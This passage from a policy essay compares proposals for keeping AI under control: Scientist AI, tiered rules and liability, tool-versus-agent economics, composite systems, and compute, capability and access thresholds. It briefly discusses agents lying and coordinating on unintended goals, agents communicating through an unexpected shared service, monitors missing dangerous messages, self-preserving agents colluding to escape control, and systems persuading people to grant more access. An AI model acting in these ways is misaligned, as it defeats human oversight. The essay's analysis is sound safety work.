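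Drexler returned to the report in 2023, after language models had spread. He thought his general picture still fitted, but he conceded some points. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. This weakened his argument that a general agent would be much more complicated to build than a set of services. He now thought people would probably build general agents, though he still saw little value in them.

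A language model that only translates may be a service simply because its operator uses it that way. Given a memory, a longer time limit and a broader instruction, it could become the general agent that the design was meant to avoid. Drexler himself expected dangerous agents to emerge fairly easily in a world full of AI services, and hoped that some of the services would help people manage them.

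### A predictor without goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, wants to build AI without goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a paper by his team, divides an agent into intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness, and argues that agency is dangerous only when all three are present. It proposes a design called Scientist AI, which would keep the intelligence, sharply reduce the affordances and have no goals.

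A developer cannot keep a model free of goals just by not giving it any. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio pointed to recent incidents in which agents coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified. His team suspects that models pick up such goals when they learn to imitate people, who have goals of their own, and when training rewards them for the effects of their answers.

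Scientist AI would take a question and a possible answer, and return the probability that the answer is correct. One part would produce theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to calculate the probability. Its training data would separate what people say from what is true. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company announcing that its product is safe. The data would record that the company made the announcement, and the system would have to assess whether the product is safe.

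*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) adds the rule that training must never reward the predictor for what happens after people use its predictions. Suppose a predictor forecasts a bank run, and customers who see the forecast rush to withdraw their money. If training rewarded forecasts that came true in this way, the predictor could learn to cause bank runs. Under the rule, it learns only from a fixed set of data, and developers may not choose between two versions by how well their forecasts turned out in use.

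The paper turns this into a bound on the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor:

probability ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among all possible predictors with about the same training error, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If at most one predictor in a million were dangerous, and training could multiply that share by at most 100, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000.

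These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because a predictor could do serious harm only by underestimating danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect *C* to be small because nothing in training rewards such coordination. The argument is plausible for elaborate deception, but it does not apply to harm that a single wrong answer could cause.

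The team intends Scientist AI to speed up science, help researchers build safer advanced AI, and check the actions of other systems. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that it could in principle check any agent, however the agent was built. For example, before an agent installed a software patch, the predictor would estimate how likely the patch was to cause harm. The same check applies to the predictor's own answers. If the chance of some harm is 1% without an answer and 3% with one, answering roughly triples the odds, and the system withholds the answer if that increase exceeds a set limit.

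A user could reintroduce the missing goals through a simple loop by asking the predictor what an agent would do to achieve an aim, carrying out the answer, reporting the result and asking again. The 2025 paper acknowledges that a user could build such a loop by accident, and that the reports would also give the system situational awareness. The later paper allows agency in separate software that people can inspect, with the predictor checking each consequential step.

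However, the bound covers only the predictor. Bengio and colleagues leave out deliberate misuse, the safety of agents built around a predictor, and interactions between several predictors. These are some of the most important cases for the component view because they concern the combination rather than a single component.

There is also no finished system to test. Bengio launched the organisation LawZero in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropic donors, to develop the design. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the work as still under way. The 2026 paper sets out what a program for converting ordinary text into suitable training data must achieve, but does not supply one.

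### Two properties but not three

Aguirre would allow systems that are strong in one or two of three properties, autonomy, generality and intelligence, but not in all three. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, calls the permitted systems "Tool AI". He thinks the world would lose "surprisingly little", because many of the most impressive systems are narrow. AlphaFold, for instance, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computing power that went into GPT-4. He accepts that cures for some diseases would take longer to find, but argues that people can build more general systems later if somebody finds a safe way.

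His proposed rules have five tiers.

| Tier | System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | No requirements | No requirements |
| 1 | Strong in one | No requirements | Depends on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approved safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm |
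| 4 | Over 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ a second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a developer's documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the third tier, it must also show that people can control the system and that nobody can remove its off-switch. The tiers therefore ban the combination only until a developer can guarantee this, which nobody can do at present. The top tier's prohibition lasts until an international agreement lifts it.

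Regulation takes years, so Aguirre would start with liability. A developer of a system with all three properties would face strict liability, meaning it would have to pay for any harm the system caused, even if no one proved fault. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover the full amount from any company responsible for the system. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that the system was weak, narrow, passive or small, or that it was reliably safe.

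Suppose an agent would earn a company $10 million a year more than a tool would, but has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of doing $20 billion of damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year, so a company that had to pay for all of it would choose the tool. But a company worth only $2 billion cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss is $2 million a year and the agent looks profitable. Aguirre would make executives personally liable for gross negligence, but he accepts that liability alone cannot prevent the largest disasters.

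The missing property could return here too, since Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that can't easily be turned into an agent. He suggests training systems to plan only a short way ahead, or to avoid questions about what to do. He also accounts for the problem in his legal definition of "passive", which requires a system to remain largely unable to act even after modest modification.

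That definition makes Aguirre's proposal much more demanding than it first appears. A leading model of late 2026 that only answers questions on a website would probably fall in the third tier, because a customer could put the same model in a scaffold that lets it act. Many other existing models would then be in that tier too, whether or not anyone was using them as agents.

Counting properties also misses some dangerous systems. Aguirre notes that he would probably put an expert virology system in a higher tier even if it were narrow and passive. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen can be dangerous if a person supplies the autonomy.

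### Whether tools can compete with agents

The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that such limits would be unstable because agents are both more profitable and more intelligent than tools. The term "tool AI" comes from Holden Karnofsky, a writer on philanthropy and AI risk. In his account, a tool calculates which action would best serve a given purpose and displays the result, whereas an agent also takes that action. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always separate calculating the best action from taking it.

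Gwern's economic argument is that people slow the system down. Suppose a program takes an hour to prepare a decision and a person takes another hour to approve it. If the program becomes 100 times faster, the whole process takes just over an hour, not quite twice as fast as before. Without the person, it takes 36 seconds, which is 200 times as fast as before. A company therefore gains more by removing the person as the program gets better.

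The person may also stop contributing anything useful. For a time, people working with chess programs played better than the programs alone, but Gwern reports that by about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as simple as clicking on the wrong square. Someone who approves thousands of good suggestions is also likely to stop checking them carefully.

The argument about intelligence is that an agent learns more efficiently because it can choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a problem. Gwern adds that an agent can always decline to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool where acting does not help, and better where it does. This assumes that the agent can learn when not to act.

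Two related arguments suggest that tools would speed up the shift to agents. *Tools want to become agents* imagines asking a tool for the best way to use its owner's resources. The tool is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act. *llms as a planning overhang* argues that systems that plan without acting would make agents more dangerous once they arrived, because the agents could use those systems' plans. It therefore considers whether developing agents sooner, while the available planners are weaker, might be better. That would be risky, because people would have less time to learn to control agents.

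Drexler argues that agents with limited tasks can do the useful work. The AI services he proposes already include them, so he does not have to show that passive tools can compete with agents. He also argues that people can supervise fast automated research without approving each step, by setting its direction and monitoring its results from outside.

Scientist AI is more vulnerable to the argument about intelligence, because its predictor must learn from a fixed dataset it does not choose. Bengio and colleagues would let separate software supply whatever agency creative work requires, and use the predictor to veto dangerous actions. This recovers some of the advantage agents have, but every check takes time, and a competitor could leave the checks out. In their 2025 paper, they accept that technical methods cannot solve this without laws and treaties. Aguirre relies on the law from the start.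 He does not need tools to be as profitable as agents in an open market, because liability would make dangerous agents more expensive.

Events have supported Gwern's economic argument. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* observes that AI companies are making their models more agentic because customers want this. The evidence on intelligence is more mixed. Language models get most of their knowledge as a tool would, by predicting text they did not choose, but companies then improve them by letting them practise as agents. So a good predictor may not need agency, but a company that owns one has a strong incentive to add it.

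### Who controls the joints

Aguirre accepts general capability when people assemble it from limited parts. In *Engineering the future*, he recommends composite systems in which several AI models and ordinary programs work together in ways that people can follow. No part would be close to AGI, and only the whole would be highly general and capable. Tomašev and colleagues call a nearly identical arrangement "patchwork AGI" and warn that it might appear without anyone noticing.

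Both can be right, because they consider different ways of connecting the parts. Aguirre imagines an engineer who chooses the parts, knows what passes between them and keeps people involved in important decisions. In Tomašev and colleagues' scenario, agents with different owners find one another and trade skills. The parts and the total capability could be the same in both cases.

By Aguirre's definitions, a composite system that is general and highly capable already has two of the three properties. It lacks autonomy, and so stays out of the third tier, only because people approve what passes between its parts. If the owner replaces those people with a program that approves everything, the system becomes autonomous without any new training. Gwern's argument also applies most strongly to these approvals, since the people giving them are likely to be the slowest part of the system.

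Under Aguirre's conditions for meaningful control, people must make the key decisions, and any system that acts by itself must have guaranteed limits on what it can do. By a guarantee he means a stated probability of failure and a good reason to believe it. Applying these conditions to the joints between capabilities would involve several kinds of work.

To limit which capabilities are combined, someone would have to know every route by which the parts can affect one another, including unintended ones. OpenAI assumed its agents were isolated, but they could all write to a shared service. A list of approved connections would not have included that service, so the owner would have to block everything not on the list and look for traffic that should not exist.

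The owner would also have to retest the whole system whenever somebody added a connection or replaced the coordinator, because either change could make a harmless group more capable. Allowing few connections is more practical than testing every possible one.

People would need to understand what the combined systems send each other. Aguirre notes that AI systems could communicate more efficiently in forms that people cannot read, and argues that readability should take priority over efficiency. Even readable messages can be too numerous for people to check. Suppose each message has a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous and getting past the monitor. In a system that exchanges 70,000 messages, the chance that at least one dangerous message gets past is about 7%. In a system that exchanges a million messages a day, the daily chance is about 63%.

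A predictor such as Scientist AI could do some of this checking. According to the 2025 paper, however, a monitor must be at least as capable as the system it monitors. For a composite system, this presumably means the whole system rather than any one part, because a plan may be dangerous as a whole even if each handoff between parts looks harmless. A group of narrow parts might therefore need a general system to monitor it.

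Finally, people must be able to stop the activity by cutting a connection between parts of the system. This works only if the connection supplies something essential that the system can't get elsewhere, and a market of agents is designed to find substitutes. The 2025 paper similarly warns that although a narrow expert system with no skill at persuasion or hacking could not escape control by itself, several self-preserving agents with complementary skills might collude.

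Engineers may find it easier to verify the software that passes messages between models than the models themselves, because that software can be much shorter and simpler. Aguirre hopes that they will be able to prove mathematically that a program has certain properties, such as an off-switch that always works. They can already prove simple properties of short programs. But such a proof would cover only the connections that somebody deliberately built. If the connected models have many owners, there may be nobody with the authority to inspect or cut the connections, and joint liability helps only if a court can work out who took part.

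### One number for a whole model

A regulator who wants a simple rule can use the amount of computation used in training, which developers can measure and can estimate before training starts. Under the European Union's AI Act, authorities presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can contest this and the European Commission can designate models below that level. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. It also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, which, as Stix and colleagues note, include loss of control.

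Compute thresholds suit the view that general intelligence is a single quantity. If more computing power brings more general intelligence, and danger depends on general intelligence, then the amount of computing power is a reasonable proxy for danger. But that amount does not show which capabilities a model has, so it cannot be used to distinguish a model trained without virology from one trained with it.

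Training compute is becoming a worse proxy even for general capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, and added that outsiders had usually overestimated how much computing power the models took.

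Those models are among the most capable in the world, yet they fall below California's threshold. They may exceed the European threshold, which is ten times lower. Aguirre's prohibition starts at 10²⁷ operations, so most of the year's Claude models used less than a tenth of the amount he would allow. He anticipated this problem, citing an estimate that the computing power needed for a given result in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁷ operations today would need 10²⁶ in about two and a half years.

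Both laws also apply their thresholds to each model separately. If ten agents use ten different models, each trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, no single model exceeds California's threshold, although their combined training used nine times that amount. Aguirre's method is better suited to composite systems because it adds up all the computation that contributed to an output, including the training of every model involved. Four models trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations each would exceed his limit if they worked together on one answer, although each is below it individually.

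His method would have been less useful against the Hugging Face attack. Hundreds of copies of one model require only one training run, so adding copies hardly changes the total. His separate limit on operations per second might apply to a very large group if regulators treated the copies as a single system.

### Separate thresholds for separate capabilities

AI companies use a more detailed approach, in which certain capabilities trigger extra safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 separately tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, with a "high" and a "critical" level for each. Google DeepMind's framework sets levels for weapons, hacking, manipulation and AI research. Anthropic's policy, revised in 2026, distinguishes help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons from help with new ones.

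This approach is closer to the component view, and it can catch a model that is outstanding in one dangerous field and mediocre elsewhere. It also does not depend on how much computing power the developer used. But somebody has to test each capability, and companies do not measure the same things. Stix and colleagues compared the thresholds for AI research in companies' 2025 policies. Anthropic's depended on whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Google DeepMind's depended on whether use of the model had already substantially sped up AI progress. Developers can test for Anthropic's threshold before release, but people might recognise that a model has met Google DeepMind's only afterwards.

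Stix and colleagues found that such thresholds do not usually account for compounding capabilities, such as moderate levels of several at once. If each limit were 0.8, the earlier system that scored 0.79 on all five parts would stay under every limit, although it was far more likely to complete its task than the system with four excellent parts and one very weak one.

The first system would exceed a limit on the product of the scores. The second would not, even though one improvement would make it the more dangerous of the two. A regulator might therefore want to know both how dangerous a system is now and how dangerous it would become if somebody improved its weakest capability.

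Some company policies cover combinations of capabilities. One entry in Anthropic's revised policy applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. The entry therefore depends on a system's access as well as its abilities, which need only be moderate. Google DeepMind has a level for models with enough situational awareness and stealth to undermine human control.

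Writing many more thresholds of this kind would be difficult. Stix and colleagues note that researchers disagree about which capabilities loss of control requires, what smaller abilities make up each one, and how much of each is too much. For example, researchers disagree about whether a system would need to copy itself. Without answers to these questions, a formula for combining capabilities would give a precise result based largely on guesswork.

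### Limiting access instead of ability

Stix and colleagues propose that policymakers work around these disagreements by limiting a system's deployment context, affordances and permissions. The deployment context is where people use a system and what they use it for. An AI system that transcribes old documents for an army poses little risk, while the same system in charge of choosing targets could do great harm.

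They consider critical infrastructure, the military and AI research especially high-stakes settings, because a fault there could have severe effects and spread before people could respond. In a few cases, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, they would refuse deployment whatever the benefits. Elsewhere, they recommend asking whether a system needs each affordance to do its job, and what else the affordance would let it do. The system should then get only the permissions its task requires, which is a long-established principle in computer security.

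The company with the planner, the code-writer and the persuader could apply this by letting the planner read the company's calendar but not send messages. The code-writer could run programs only on an isolated computer. The persuader could draft letters, but a person would have to send them. None of the three could pass work to another without approval. The company would not need to know how much planning ability is dangerous, because the limits would restrict a strong planner as well as a weak one.

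*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly concludes that an agent's instructions, tools and surroundings must be safe, as well as its model. This approach deals with combinations more directly than capability thresholds do, because many connections between systems are affordances. A new connection would need a reason and permission, as access to a bank account would.

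But the owner can limit only the affordances that somebody has recognised. Stix and colleagues recommend considering every action that an affordance would enable, which is difficult, as the message board shows. The agents found a new use for a shared service that was there for another purpose. Limits on access are also easy to reverse. Restoring knowledge that a developer filtered out of the training data takes suitable texts and further training, whereas restoring a permission may take a few seconds. When a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, each user decides what it may do.

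Stix and colleagues admit that limiting access has two longer-term weaknesses. It makes a system less useful, so companies and governments will be tempted to relax the limits as AI improves, especially if their rivals do. More advanced systems might also persuade people to grant them more access, or find a way around the limits. The 2025 paper on Scientist AI points out that even a system confined to an isolated computer can influence the people who operate it. Limits on access therefore depend partly on keeping the system's ability to persuade fairly low.
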